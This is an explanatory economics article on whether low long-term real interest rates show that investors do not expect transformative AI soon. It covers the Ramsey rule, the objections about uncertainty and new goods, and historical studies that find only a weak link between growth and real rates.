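# Do Low Real Bond Yields Show That Markets Do Not Expect AGI? The Evidence on Growth and Interest Rates

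## The argument from low bond yields to long AGI timelines

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. Some economists argue that if investors expected AGI soon, long-term real interest rates, meaning interest rates minus expected inflation, would be very high. Because these rates are ordinary, they conclude that investors do not expect AGI soon. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish set out this reasoning in *AGI and the EMH*, a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Critics reply that real rates have followed economic growth too loosely in the past to show what investors expect.

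The post is strictly about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. In the yield argument, the term means more specifically AI that raises world growth to 30% a year or more, or that causes human extinction. An AI boom that raised growth from 2% to 4% would not qualify, and bond yields could look fairly ordinary during it. In this debate, a "timeline" is a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive.

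### What a long real yield measures

A government bond is a loan to a government, and its yield is the annual return to someone who buys at today's price and holds the bond until it matures. When the price falls, the yield rises, because the buyer spends less to receive the same payments.

An ordinary bond pays fixed sums of money, so its yield, called the nominal yield, has to cover the inflation that buyers expect as well as any real return. Payments on Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), the American inflation-linked bonds, rise with consumer prices, so their yield is a real yield. On 2 December 2026 the 30-year nominal yield was 5.42% and the 30-year TIPS yield was 3.28%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Selected Interest Rates* (2026). The gap of 2.14 percentage points is roughly the inflation investors expect, plus some compensation for the risk of being wrong about it.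 TIPS yields are an imperfect measure of the real rate because, as Chow and colleagues concede, they are also affected by risk premiums, thin trading and quirks in the design of the bonds.

Real yields can be negative. In November 2021 Britain sold an index-linked bond, or gilt, maturing in 2073 at a real yield of −2.39%. Buyers paid £355.95 for each £100 of principal, according to the UK Debt Management Office's *Syndicated Launch of £1.1 Billion of 0⅛% Index-linked Treasury Gilt 2073* (2021). By 2073 they will have received about £106 in 2021 prices, including interest.

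The yield on a 30-year bond today depends on what investors expect interest rates to be in the 2040s, because someone with money to lend for thirty years can either buy the bond or make thirty one-year loans in a row. If investors became convinced that one-year loans in the 2040s would pay 20% after inflation, few would lock in 3% until 2056. They would sell their long bonds, prices would fall, and the 30-year yield would rise now. The two strategies need not pay exactly the same, because investors usually want some extra yield, called the term premium, for tying up their money.

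We can apply the same logic to particular decades using forward rates, which are the interest rates for future periods implied by today's bond prices. On 2 December 2026, the real yields on 10-, 20- and 30-year TIPS were 2.91%, 3.14% and 3.28%. If we treat each bond as making a single payment at the end, which introduces only a small error, twenty years at 3.14% gives the same return as ten years at 2.91% followed by ten at about 3.4%. That is the forward rate for 2036 to 2046, and the same calculation gives about 3.6% for 2046 to 2056. Investors were in effect willing to lend at these rates, which a believer in AGI by 2040 would find remarkably low.

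### The argument of January 2023

The post starts from the Ramsey rule, a standard result in economics, in which the real rate equals impatience plus expected consumption growth times θ, a number that sets how strongly the rate responds to growth. Aligned AI, which does what people want, would make the economy grow explosively. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save today and some reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. With θ at 1 and impatience at 1% a year, Chow and colleagues calculate that if growth were certain to jump from 2% to 30%, the real rate would rise from 3% to 31%.

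Unaligned AI, which pursues its own aims, might kill everyone. That prospect also discourages saving, since nobody would be left to spend the money. The post gives the example of a person who thinks humanity has a 50% chance of dying out within the year and who otherwise expects the same income as now. If that person borrows $10 at zero interest, they expect to repay $5 on average, because they will repay the loan only if humanity survives. Borrowing remains attractive to them until the real rate reaches 100%.

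Both outcomes push real rates up, so an observer of bond yields does not need to know which one investors expect. This is a strength of the argument and the reason it uses real rates instead of share prices. Expecting unaligned AI would not lead investors to bid up shares in AI companies, and even expecting aligned AI might lower share prices, by raising the rate at which investors discount future profits.

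The remaining step is to observe that real rates were not high. At the end of 2022 the 30-year US real yield was 1.6%, and real rates had never gone above 5% in the authors' inflation-linked data. To judge how far from "high" the yield was, they put a well-known forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra into a simple model. Her forecast gives about a 45% chance of transformative AI by 2043, which raises the 30-year real rate in the model from 2.8% to 5.9%. A 50% chance by 2027 would have added 13 percentage points. The authors concluded that the market was "decisively rejecting" timelines under ten years and did not seem to put high odds on transformative AI even 30 to 50 years out.

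They offered two explanations for low real yields. Either AGI timelines are long and investors know it, or investors are making an enormous mistake. If it is a mistake, people who recognize it could bet on rising rates or borrow cheaply before rates rise.

The choice between those readings depends on the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that a security's price already reflects the public information about it, so nobody should expect to beat the market systematically. Prices can still be wrong under this hypothesis, as long as nobody can tell in which direction. Chow and colleagues take it as a reasonable starting point and give striking cases in support, including the 461% rise in lithium producers' shares after the hydrogen bomb tests of 1954, when the use of lithium in the bombs was still secret.

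Readers of the post were less sure. One commenter doubted that traders had any probability of transformative AI in mind. Prices can only combine views that investors hold. Others argued over how markets responded to the early weeks of Covid-19. The US stock market began to crash on 20 February 2020, and a commenter who had been planning since 6 February to spend weeks indoors called this a clear failure. Another replied that 21 February was the first day on which at least three countries besides China had ten or more new cases, so investors may have been waiting for proof of spread. Whether or not investors were two weeks late, the episode is weak evidence about how well markets price events twenty years away. The post lists tests of long-range market forecasts among the work still to do.

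Both readings assume that yields reveal what investors believe, and they differ only on whether the belief is correct. But investors' beliefs about AI may not affect yields in a way we can identify. Assuming that markets are efficient does not resolve this. Economists have known since Eugene Fama's work in 1970 that any test of whether prices are right also tests the model that defines "right", which is called the joint hypothesis problem. Yields may be low because investors are unworried about AI or inattentive to it, but the model used to interpret those yields may also be poor.

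### Real yields from 2021 to late 2026

Yields have changed a good deal since the post appeared. The table gives them in percent per year, with a date in brackets where the nearest available figure is from a different date.

| Real yield | End of 2021 | January 2023 | End of 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US 10-year | −0.99 | 1.29 | 2.18 (June 2026) | 2.91 |
| US 30-year | −0.42 | 1.42 | 2.58 | 3.28 |
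| UK long gilt | −2.39 | −0.39 (November 2022) | 2.37 | 2.50 |

The US figures for late 2026 are the Federal Reserve's for 2 December. The earlier ones are monthly averages from FRED, the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The 10-year yields for 2021 and 2023 come from FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2025), and the one for June 2026 comes from its 2026 update. The earlier 30-year figures come from FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). The 20-year yield, which usually falls between the other two, averaged 2.50% in May 2026, according to *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 20-Year Constant Maturity* (2026) from ALFRED, a companion database to FRED. It reached 3.14% on 2 December.

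The British row mixes bonds of different lengths. The first two figures are for the gilt maturing in 2073, which Britain sold again a year after its launch, as the UK Debt Management Office's *Syndicated Re-opening of £1.5 Billion of 0⅛% Index-linked Treasury Gilt 2073* (2022) records. The 2025 figure comes from the sale of a 2052 gilt that November, reported in the UK Debt Management Office's *Quarterly Review*, and the last comes from the sale of a 2049 gilt on 3 September 2026, reported in the UK Debt Management Office's *Result of the Sale by Auction* (2026). The change of bond does not explain the rise, because the 2073 gilt's own yield had climbed to 1.18% by December 2024, in a sale by the UK Debt Management Office (2024). Comparing British real yields with American ones also takes some care, because index-linked gilts follow the retail price index, which usually rises faster than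 the consumer price index used for TIPS.

These yields are no longer low by recent standards. The 10-year figure for 2 December is higher than any monthly average from 2003 to 2024, including the 2.89% of November 2008, during the financial crisis. The 30-year yield has risen 3.7 points since the end of 2021, more than the three points that Cotra's forecast was supposed to add. This does not show that investors have adopted Cotra's view, because half of the rise came before February 2023, and Chow and colleagues attribute the 2022 part to high inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy, which seems right. A weaker form of their premise still holds, since a real yield of 3.3% is far below what their model gives for investors who think transformative AI is more likely than not within a few years. In March 2026 Chow's co-author Basil Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's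 hopes for growth were not yet visible in interest rates, on the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

### The objection from a loose historical link

The critics' strongest argument is about what can be inferred from yields. Expected growth is only one of many influences on real rates. Ageing populations save more, government borrowing rises and falls, central banks buy and sell bonds, and pension funds that owe inflation-linked pensions want inflation-linked bonds at almost any price. If growth has explained little of the past variation in real rates, a yield mostly reflects other influences. Its level is then weak evidence of the growth that investors expect, even if the Ramsey rule is exactly true.

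Some of the critics' best evidence comes from the post itself. By its account, forces unrelated to AI moved the 30-year real yield by about two percentage points during 2022. In its model, a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 adds only 1.1 points, and a 10% chance adds half a point. Neither view is fringe, and if investors held either one, the effect could easily go unnoticed in the data.

Chow and colleagues answer that growth of 30% a year would be a large enough change to outweigh everything else that affects yields. This is a good answer for confident, short timelines, because nothing in the record of inflation-linked bonds looks like a 13-point rise, and no plausible shift in pensions or central banking would hide one. The answer fails if markets give AGI only a modest probability or expect it at a distant date.

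Arguments about the post often make no progress because the two sides are answering different questions. One question is whether economic theory predicts that expected transformative AI raises real rates. The textbook model predicts this, but not every model does. In a model by Maresca, described in an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls to near zero. If a model like this is right, people who expect AGI should expect low yields, and the argument fails whatever the historical data show.

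Chow and colleagues plotted inflation-linked yields in the US, Britain, Australia and Canada against growth over the following 10 to 20 years, and found that higher yields tended to precede faster growth. They ran no formal tests and acknowledged the weaknesses of the evidence. Two or three decades of bond data cover only two or three non-overlapping ten-year periods per country, and the four economies tend to boom and slump together. Historical studies that reach back further find a weaker link between real rates and growth.

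Even if expected growth affects real interest rates, the link may be too loose to infer investors' growth expectations from bond yields. Suppose that each extra point of expected growth adds exactly one point to the real rate, on top of a base of 1%, but that other factors together typically push the rate 1.5 points up or down. Allowing for deviations of up to twice that size, a yield of 1.6% would fit expected growth of anywhere from about −2% to nearly 4%. That range is nearly useless as a forecast of the next decade's growth, but it would still rule out 15%, let alone 30%.

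A poor historical correlation is therefore less damaging to the argument than critics sometimes suppose, provided that real interest rates respond as strongly to growth at 30% as they did at 2%. No country in the sample has grown nearly that fast, so the bond data cannot show whether this is true. The argument rests almost entirely on theory in the extreme cases, where it is most persuasive.

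## Why faster expected growth should raise real rates, and the exceptions

The Ramsey rule comes from a choice between consuming now and consuming later. Suppose a person will consume 100 units this year and 101 next year, and is deciding whether to save one more unit. If they save it, they give up this year's marginal utility, the benefit of consuming one more unit, which usually falls as consumption rises. Next year they get back 1 + r units, where r is the real interest rate. They value each of those units less than a unit today, partly because they are impatient, discounting the future at a rate ρ, and partly because they will already be consuming slightly more, so an extra unit will matter less.

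They stop adjusting their saving when the cost equals the benefit:

u′(C₀) = (1 + r) × u′(C₁) / (1 + ρ)

C₀ and C₁ are consumption this year and next, and u′ is marginal utility. Economists usually assume that marginal utility falls by about θ percent when consumption rises by 1 percent. If consumption grows at rate g, the condition becomes

1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^θ

For small numbers this is very close to r = ρ + θg, the Ramsey rule. Someone with a high θ strongly dislikes being poor now and rich later, so if they expect to get richer, they will lend only at a high rate.

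One person can save less at a given interest rate, but a whole economy cannot do this so easily, because people cannot consume next year's output today. If everyone expects to be richer and tries to borrow, few people are willing to lend, and the rate rises until people are content to delay their spending.

With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, growth of 1% gives a real rate of 2%. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) considered this close to actual rates in rich countries. Growth of 30% gives the 31% in their earlier post. For the person above, who would consume 130 next year, an extra unit then is worth only 77% of what it is worth now, so a borrower has to offer enough interest to make up the difference. The rate depends heavily on θ, which economists usually put between 0.5 and 5, so it could be anywhere from 16% to 151%. Even 16% is about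 five times the current 30-year real yield.

The rule applies separately to each future period. If investors expected ten years of 1% growth followed by ten years at 30%, the forward rate for the second decade would be 31% and the 20-year yield about 16%. The 10-year yield would stay at 2% if people did not change their spending in the meantime, so it is a poor guide to whether investors expect a boom that starts in year eleven.

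Chow and colleagues examine whether the rule still holds when, as in reality, some households cannot borrow freely and people worry about losing their jobs. In a benchmark model by Iván Werning, households save more because their future incomes are uncertain, which is called precautionary saving. This lowers the real rate by a fixed amount, but each extra point of growth still adds θ points to it. A simple overlapping-generations model gives a similar result. The relationship is less simple when income risk rises and falls with the economy, or when the gains from growth go to only a few people.

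### How uncertainty lowers the real rate

The calculation so far assumes that people know how fast consumption will grow. Suppose instead that someone consuming 100 this year will consume either 200 or 50 next year, with equal odds. Average consumption next year is 125, so expected growth is 25%. With θ at 1, an extra unit of consumption will be worth half as much as now if consumption doubles and twice as much if it halves. On average, it will be worth 1.25 times as much as now, so this person would be willing to save even at a real rate of about −19%.

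The usual tool for this calculation is the stochastic discount factor, the value today of one unit of consumption in a given future state. Andrews and Farboodi (2026) explain in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that the price of a safe bond is the average of this factor across all possible futures. Poor futures get a large weight in the average because an extra unit is worth most there. If an economy becomes so abundant that an extra unit is worth nothing, the discount factor is zero. The more likely investors think that future is, the lower the bond's price and the higher the real rate.

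If growth follows a lognormal distribution, a common assumption that makes the algebra easy, the rule becomes

r = ρ + θg − ½θ²Var

Here g is average growth in logarithms, which is close to percentage growth when the numbers are small, and Var is the variance of log growth. News about AI could plausibly raise both. The table shows the resulting real rate, with impatience at 1%.

| Investors' view of growth | Average growth | Standard deviation | Real rate, θ = 1 | Real rate, θ = 2 |
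|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 2% | 2% | 2.98% | 4.92% |
| Slightly faster, much less certain | 3% | 15% | 2.88% | 2.50% |
| Explosive and uncertain | 30% | 15% | 29.88% | 56.50% |

In the second row, investors expect faster average growth than before, but the real rate has fallen, by more than two percentage points if θ is 2. An economist who saw only the yield would wrongly conclude that investors expected slower growth. This makes small movements in yields very hard to interpret.

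Uncertainty is much less of a problem in the third row. If average growth rose from 2% to 30%, with θ at 1, the standard deviation of growth would have to be about 75% to cancel the effect on real rates. That implies roughly a one-in-six chance that consumption falls by more than a third in a single year. Investors confident of explosive growth would be unlikely to believe that too.

Many investors would be unsure whether explosive growth will happen at all. Chow and colleagues note that bond prices then weight each possible future by its probability and by the marginal utility of consumption in it. After ten years of 30% growth, people consume nearly 14 times as much as they did at the start, compared with 1.2 times as much after ten years of 2% growth. With θ at 1, an extra unit of consumption is worth about 11 times as much in the slow-growth future. That future therefore mostly determines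 the price of a 10-year bond unless investors think it very unlikely, so a modest probability of explosive growth moves the yield by less than the change in average growth would suggest.

### Firms' demand for capital

Real rates can also rise because firms want to borrow more. A firm gains by buying a machine on credit if the machine brings in more than the interest and wear and tear cost. If AI makes computer chips, data centers and power stations more profitable, firms will compete for the available savings and bid up the rate.

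Several policymakers and economists expect this. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2026) argued in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* that a lasting productivity boom would raise investment and might lead households to save less, since they would expect higher wages. Both would push up r*, the real short-term rate expected once temporary shocks have passed. Barr had already raised his estimate of r* modestly because of higher productivity. The Fed's vice chair, Philip Jefferson (2026), described the same two effects in *Economic Outlook and Supply-Side (Dis)Inflation Dynamics* and expected the rate to rise "at least temporarily".

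Others put more weight on investment. Paul Krugman, in *No, AI Doesn’t Justify Lower Interest Rates*, notes that business investment drives up prices and causes shortages, for instance of memory chips. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Bloomberg Opinion's *AI Could Have A Surprising Effect On Interest Rates* (2024), compared AGI to billions of new workers joining the world economy at about the same time, and thought it might raise investment by 5% of US GDP or more. Ageing societies that are spending their savings would struggle to finance that investment. Cowen expected real rates to stay high for several decades, until the new wealth had replenished savings, and then to fall again.

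A year earlier Cowen had been less convinced. In *How will artificial intelligence affect real interest rates?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), he argued that the owners of capital capture little of the gain from fundamental inventions, and asked whether Gutenberg was a billionaire. This is a fair point about inventors' fortunes, but it has less force for interest rates, which depend on the return on an additional press or data center, whoever profits from the original idea. We can infer little from Gutenberg's wealth about how much a printer in Venice would have paid to borrow money for a press.

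The effects of lower saving and higher investment can't be calculated separately and added together, because a single interest rate has to balance the two. In the textbook model, families live forever and will, in the long run, supply as much capital as firms want at a rate of ρ + θg, so the rate rises permanently only if growth does. *What Next for r\*?* (Rachel, 2025) uses a model in which people retire and die. Households then hold more wealth only if it earns a higher return, so firms' demand for capital also affects the long-run rate. In the paper's AI scenario, r\* in the advanced economies rises by about one percentage point over several years.

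A rise of that size is far below 31%. It also requires much less foresight, because companies borrowing today can push up rates whether or not bond buyers believe in AGI. Halperin thinks this is probably happening already, and on the Mercatus Center podcast he mentioned a bond issue of about $27 billion by Meta. Somewhat higher yields during a data center boom are therefore weak evidence that investors expect transformative AI, since an ordinary investment boom would have the same effect.

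### Why the sign depends on the horizon

The claim that high real rates go with fast growth is about the next few decades. It is consistent with the fact that central banks can usually slow the economy by raising interest rates, because that slowdown happens over the next year or two.

Prices and wages take time to adjust. When a central bank raises its nominal rate, inflation does not immediately rise to match, so the real rate goes up and people postpone spending. Suppose the one-year real rate rises from 2% to 4%, with ρ at 1% and θ at 1. By the Ramsey rule, people now want their consumption to grow by 3% over the year instead of 1%. If next year's consumption is unchanged, this year's has to fall by about 2%. The higher rate causes a recession now and faster growth afterwards. An economist who compared short-term rates with growth in the same year could easily find a negative relationship,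 even if everyone followed the rule.

Over decades, prices and wages adjust, central banks lose most of their power over real rates, and expected growth helps determine them. For this reason, Chow and colleagues argue that tests of the theory should use long-term rates. The distinction is hard to apply because the rates that slow an economy are those above r*, and nobody can observe r* directly. A real rate of 3% might be restrictive in one decade and normal in another.

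The early years of an AI boom could be confusing for the same reason. In May 2026 Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, argued that the right policy depends on whether people see a productivity surge coming, according to Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026). He compared 1995, when a surge was under way but few had recognized it, with 1999, when everyone was celebrating it. If the extra output comes as a surprise, supply can run ahead of spending and inflation can fall, which gives a central bank room to cut rates. If people expect it, they start spending before the output arrives, which gives the central bank more reason to worry about inflation and raise rates. Short-term real rates could therefore fall at the start of a boom that eventually raised them a great deal.

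### People who care about their relative position

Faster growth raises the real rate only if it lowers the value of an extra unit of consumption, and some economists doubt that it always does. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Philip Trammell describes a model by Jordi Galí in which people try to keep up with the Joneses. Someone who suddenly became three times richer today might have little use for another dollar. But if they expect to be three times richer in 40 years, when everyone else will be too, an extra dollar then would still help them compete.

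In the extreme version, people care only about the gap between their own consumption and the average. Chow and colleagues concede that an AI boom that enriched everyone equally would then not affect the real rate. But they argue that rates would still rise as long as people care at least partly about their own consumption regardless of what others consume. People surely do, since a warm house is pleasant even if the neighbours have one too.

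The extreme result also depends on measuring status by the absolute gap. Suppose people care instead about the ratio of their consumption to the average, so that consuming twice the average gives the same status however rich society is. As everyone gets richer, an extra dollar becomes a smaller fraction of the average and buys less status. Its value falls in line with growth, and the real rate is ρ + g. Even people who cared only about status would then demand a real rate of 31% in the benchmark case. Concern for relative consumption complicates the argument, but defeats it only if that concern takes a rather special form.

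People may also get used to their own past standard of living. Trammell points out that someone who expects to develop expensive tastes will want money even when they are rich. Chow and colleagues report that the real rate still rises with growth in models that include this effect.

### New goods that keep marginal utility high

The objection from new goods is harder to answer. Nicholas Decker put it briefly in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (Marginal Revolution, January 2025). Televisions have become cheaper, but also much better. If AI greatly improved what people could buy without changing prices, a dollar would bring more satisfaction in the future than it does now. People would then want to save more, and falling interest rates might be a sign that AGI is coming. Paul Scanlon's *New goods and asset prices* (2019) had already built this effect into a standard model of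 asset prices, where growth in the number of product groups encourages saving and lowers the risk-free rate.

Trammell's version shows exactly what the objection requires. He imagines a society, loosely based on the Golden Horde, whose only consumer good is horses. After the first few dozen, another horse adds very little, and no number of horses would make up for the lack of modern medicine. Now let the range of products grow over time. If people spread their spending evenly, the value of an extra unit depends on consumption per product. When consumption and the product range both double, people have the same amount of each product as before, and an extra unit is worth just as much. The Ramsey rule becomes

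r = ρ + θ(g − n)

where n is the growth rate of the product range. Only products that do something really new count towards n. A loaf of bread twice the size does not.

If n equals g, the real rate stays at 1% in the benchmark however fast the economy grows, and if n is larger, the rate is lower still. But new goods have been arriving for centuries, and economists' estimates of θ already reflect them. Suppose consumption grows by 2% a year, the product range grows by 1%, and the true θ is 2. The real rate is then 3%. An economist who ignored new goods would infer that θ is 1, and would predict a rate of 31% if growth reached 30%. If the product range then grew by 15%, again half as fast as consumption, the prediction would be right, because 1 + 2 × (30 − 15) is also 31. The objection therefore works only if AI makes the product range grow faster relative to consumption than it did in the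 past.

Some indirect evidence supports the idea that new goods matter. People avoid financial risk as if marginal utility fell steeply with consumption, but they save for a richer future as if it fell gently. New goods could explain both behaviours, as Trammell argued in a 2023 paper (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods*, 2023). Habits, competition with neighbours, or preferences that treat risk and time separately could also explain them, and Trammell does not claim that new goods are the main explanation.

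In a comment on the forum post *agi cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, he judged that new goods have historically "significantly mitigated but not overturned" the fall in marginal utility as people get richer. His best guess was that an AI boom would also lower marginal utility, and that most investors who expected a boom would expect that effect. On that view, interest rates do not directly reveal investors' beliefs about AGI, but a low rate is still evidence that most investors do not expect AGI soon.

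In Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, Halperin called new goods one of the two or three best arguments against his thesis. He first replied that growth and real rates have tended to rise together across countries, despite the new products of recent decades. His second reply was that people whose incomes double every two or three years will be able to afford the new goods without saving for them. The second reply is good if the new goods are cheap, because people would soon own them all and have little use for more money. It is weaker if some of them are very expensive. Life extension, which commenters on the forum post raised, is the obvious example. Someone who thought that money in 2045 might buy an extra century of life would have an excellent reason to save, though its strength would depend on the price.

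Halperin also said that he knew of no definitive work separating growth in new kinds of goods from growth in the quantity of old ones. Without such work, nobody can say with much confidence how far AI would have to depart from past growth for the objection to hold. The distinction also affects how transformative AI is defined. Trammell (2026) argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that technological progress could speed up enormously while measured GDP growth barely changed. Investors who expected this might be right about AI and still see no reason to demand 31% on their bonds.

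### Short-sighted households

Many households do not plan decades ahead, and few are probably cutting their pension contributions because of AI. If nobody looked ahead, the prospect of AGI could not affect today's rates. Chow and colleagues reply that only financial markets need to look ahead, and cite a model by Dupraz, Le Bihan and Matheron that combines short-sighted consumers with forward-looking markets.

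Those markets would still need a reason to expect high short-term rates in the future. If households did not consider, even during the boom, how much richer they would be the following year, they might keep saving as before. Upward pressure on rates would then have to come mainly from firms' demand for capital, which could be very large in an economy growing at 30%. The Ramsey rule alone does not measure that demand.

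## Historical studies that find a weak link between growth and real rates

If the Ramsey rule describes actual economies, real interest rates should have been high in the decades and countries where people expected fast growth. Economists have looked for this pattern in data going back to the fourteenth century. They have mostly found a weak relationship, and its sign often depends on which years they include.

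These studies usually measure the link by its correlation, a number between −1 and 1. At 1, growth and the real rate always rise together in a fixed proportion, and at 0 there is no such tendency in either direction. A correlation shows how closely two things move together, not how much one rises with the other. If trend growth typically varies by half a percentage point and other influences move the real rate by two points, the correlation is only 0.24 even when each extra point of growth adds a full point to the rate. A low correlation is therefore good evidence that growth has not been the main influence on real rates, but much weaker evidence that growth has no effect.

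### American data since the 1870s

The US Social Security fund lends its reserves to the government, so its finances depend on interest rates as well as wage growth. With a grant from the Social Security Administration, Hansen and Seshadri (2013), in *Uncovering the Relationship between Real Interest Rates and Economic Growth*, studied whether one tends to be high when the other is low. They calculated real rates by subtracting each year's actual inflation from long-term government bond rates for 1901 to 1937 and from the rates on the fund's own bonds for 1938 to 2011. They then compared these real rates with growth in productivity, wages and (from 1930) GDP, using two statistical methods for each. The six correlations, between averages over very long periods, range from −0.09 to −0.32, with a mean of −0.20.

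Given how much the two series have varied, that mean implies a real rate 0.36 points lower when GDP growth is one point higher. Hansen and Seshadri present this as the effect of a sudden rise in trend growth, but their evidence is too imprecise for such a forecast. None of the six estimates differs significantly from zero. One of the 90% confidence intervals for GDP runs from −0.66 to 0.56, so the data don't rule out a fairly strong positive link.

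Hamilton, Harris and colleagues (2015), in *The Equilibrium Real Funds Rate*, used short-term rates, mostly ones set by central banks. They estimated expected inflation with an equation that predicts next year's inflation from this year's, using only the latest thirty years of data at each point. For recent decades, they used quarterly data and a shorter window. They then averaged growth and the real rate over business cycles, from one peak to the next, or over ten years. The table shows their correlations for the United States, with and without a few observations.

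| US data | Correlation | After leaving some out |
|---|---|---|
| 7 business cycles ending 1969–2007 | −0.40 | 0.32 without the cycle ending in 1981 |
| 29 business cycles ending 1873–2007 | 0.23 | −0.23 without the cycles ending in 1920 and 1948 |
| Ten-year averages ending 1968–2014 | 0.39 | −0.19 without those ending after 2007 |
| Ten-year averages ending 1879–2014 | −0.25 | 0.31 without those ending in 1930–1950 |

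The most influential observations come from unusual times. In the cycle that ended in 1948, output shrank by 2.6% a year as the government wound down war production, and the real rate averaged −4.8% because prices jumped while interest rates stayed low. The cycle that ended in 1920 was similar. The correlation across the 29 cycles is positive only because these two combine very low growth with very low real rates. The short cycle that ended in 1981 weakens the correlation, since growth was slow while the Federal Reserve fought inflation with a real rate that averaged about 6%. These episodes had little to do with what people thought about growth over the following decades.

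Even the correlation of 0.23 is weak. Growth accounts for only about 5% of the variation in real rates across those cycles, according to Econbrowser's *What is the new normal for the real interest rate?* (2015). Hamilton and colleagues still thought the theoretical case for a link was very strong, and concluded that other forces, such as financial regulation and bubbles, had obscured the link.

Lunsford and West (2018), in *Some Evidence on Secular Drivers of U.S. Safe Real Rates*, compared more than thirty possible influences on American short-term real rates between 1890 and 2016. To estimate real rates, they assumed that people expected no inflation before the First World War, and they forecast inflation for later years from the previous twenty years of inflation. They then filtered out movements that lasted less than ten years. Growth in GDP per person had little connection with the real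 rate over the full period, but the two were positively related after 1950.

More surprisingly, all six of their correlations between productivity growth and the real rate were negative, and most were statistically significant. They measured productivity as total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labor and capital do not explain. They used a lenient standard of significance because 127 years contain only twelve separate ten-year averages. But the pattern also appears outside wars and depressions. From the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s, productivity growth picked up while real rates fell. *Productivity Growth and Real Interest Rates in the Long Run* (Lunsford, 2017) had found a negative correlation for 1914 to 2016 as a whole but one near zero since the Second World War, so the sign of the correlation in recent decades may depend on the method.

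Growth in hours worked, by contrast, went with higher real rates both before and after 1950. This is awkward for the argument about AI, because an AI boom would raise output per hour without requiring more hours. One could reply, using Tyler Cowen's comparison of AGI to billions of new workers, that AI would act like an increase in hours, since AI systems also need equipment. Lunsford and West suspect that hours have a strong effect partly because they can rise without any increase in the number of savers, and AI systems would not have savings of their own (though their owners would). This reply is reasonable, but no episode since 1890 resembles AGI closely enough to test it.

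All three American datasets include the world wars, when the Ramsey rule would hardly have held. GDP grew by 10% a year in the cycle that ended in 1944, while the real rate was −1.7%. But much of the extra output was tanks and aircraft, and families could not buy new cars at any price, so they were not getting richer in the sense that matters for saving. The government also held down its borrowing costs and sold much of its debt to buyers who had little choice.

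### Comparisons between countries

Hamilton and colleagues also compared average growth with average real short-term rates in up to twenty countries. The correlation was 0.23 for 2004 to 2014, 0.63 for the twenty years to 2014, 0.42 for the thirty years and 0.36 for a little over forty. These positive correlations are the paper's best support for the theory, but they are fragile too. Over the thirty years, Australia had both the fastest growth and the highest real rate, and the correlation among the other fourteen countries is about zero.

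Short-term rates are a poor test because central banks move them to manage recessions and inflation. In *Why so low for so long?*, Borio, Disyatat and colleagues (2017) used yields on ten-year government bonds in 19 rich countries from 1870 to 2016, excluding the world wars. To get real yields, they subtracted a forecast of average inflation over the following ten years, made with an equation re-estimated on the latest twenty years of data. Over the whole period, each extra percentage point of annual GDP growth was associated with a real yield 0.09 points lower. From 1980 onwards, it was associated with a real yield 0.09 points higher, and under the gold standard before 1914 the effect was close to zero.

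The paper tests many variations, including short-term rates and five- and ten-year averages, without finding a stable link. Dropping another five years after each world war changed the full-period figure only from −0.09 to −0.07, so the wars do not explain the result. Real rates did shift when countries changed their monetary regime, for instance by leaving the gold standard or adopting inflation targets. The paper concludes that monetary policy may affect real rates for much longer than economists usually assume.

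If money can cross borders, world growth should affect a country's interest rate more than its own growth does. When one country booms, foreigners can lend to it, so its rate rises less than it would if the country had to rely on its own savers. A worldwide boom has no outside lenders. Borio and colleagues did find a larger effect for world growth after 1950. Allowing for population, inequality and several other influences, an extra point of growth across their 19 countries together went with a yield 0.14 points higher, compared with 0.02 for an extra point in one country alone. Over the whole period since 1870, however, the effect of world growth was only 0.01.

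Sceptics often cite postwar Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and reform-era China, which at their fastest grew by around 10% a year without correspondingly high real interest rates. Governments there held down many interest rates by regulation and made it hard to move money abroad, so savers had few alternatives. These countries were also catching up by adopting technology that richer countries already had, while most of the world economy grew far more slowly. An AI boom would differ in both respects. But controls do not fully explain the weak link. According to figures from Hamilton and colleagues, South Korea grew three percentage points a year faster than Japan between 2004 and 2014, yet had a lower real short-term rate (0.7% against 1.3%).

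### Seven centuries of government debt

The longest record is in *Long-Run Trends in Long-Maturity Real Rates, 1311–2022* (Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing, 2024), which covers long-term government debt in the advanced economies. Real rates have fallen by about 1.6 basis points a year, according to a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, *The Real Interest Rate Decline in Long Historical Perspective*. Over seven centuries, that adds up to about 11 percentage points.

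Growth, by contrast, increased. Income per person hardly rose over most of the medieval and early modern period, but in rich countries it has risen by roughly 1 to 2% a year since the nineteenth century. With θ at 1, the Ramsey rule implies that this faster growth should have raised the real rate by one or two percentage points. In an earlier version of the paper, *Long-Run Trends in Long-Maturity Real Rates 1311-2021* (2022), Rogoff and his co-authors concluded that productivity and demographic factors "appear to show no promising causal role".

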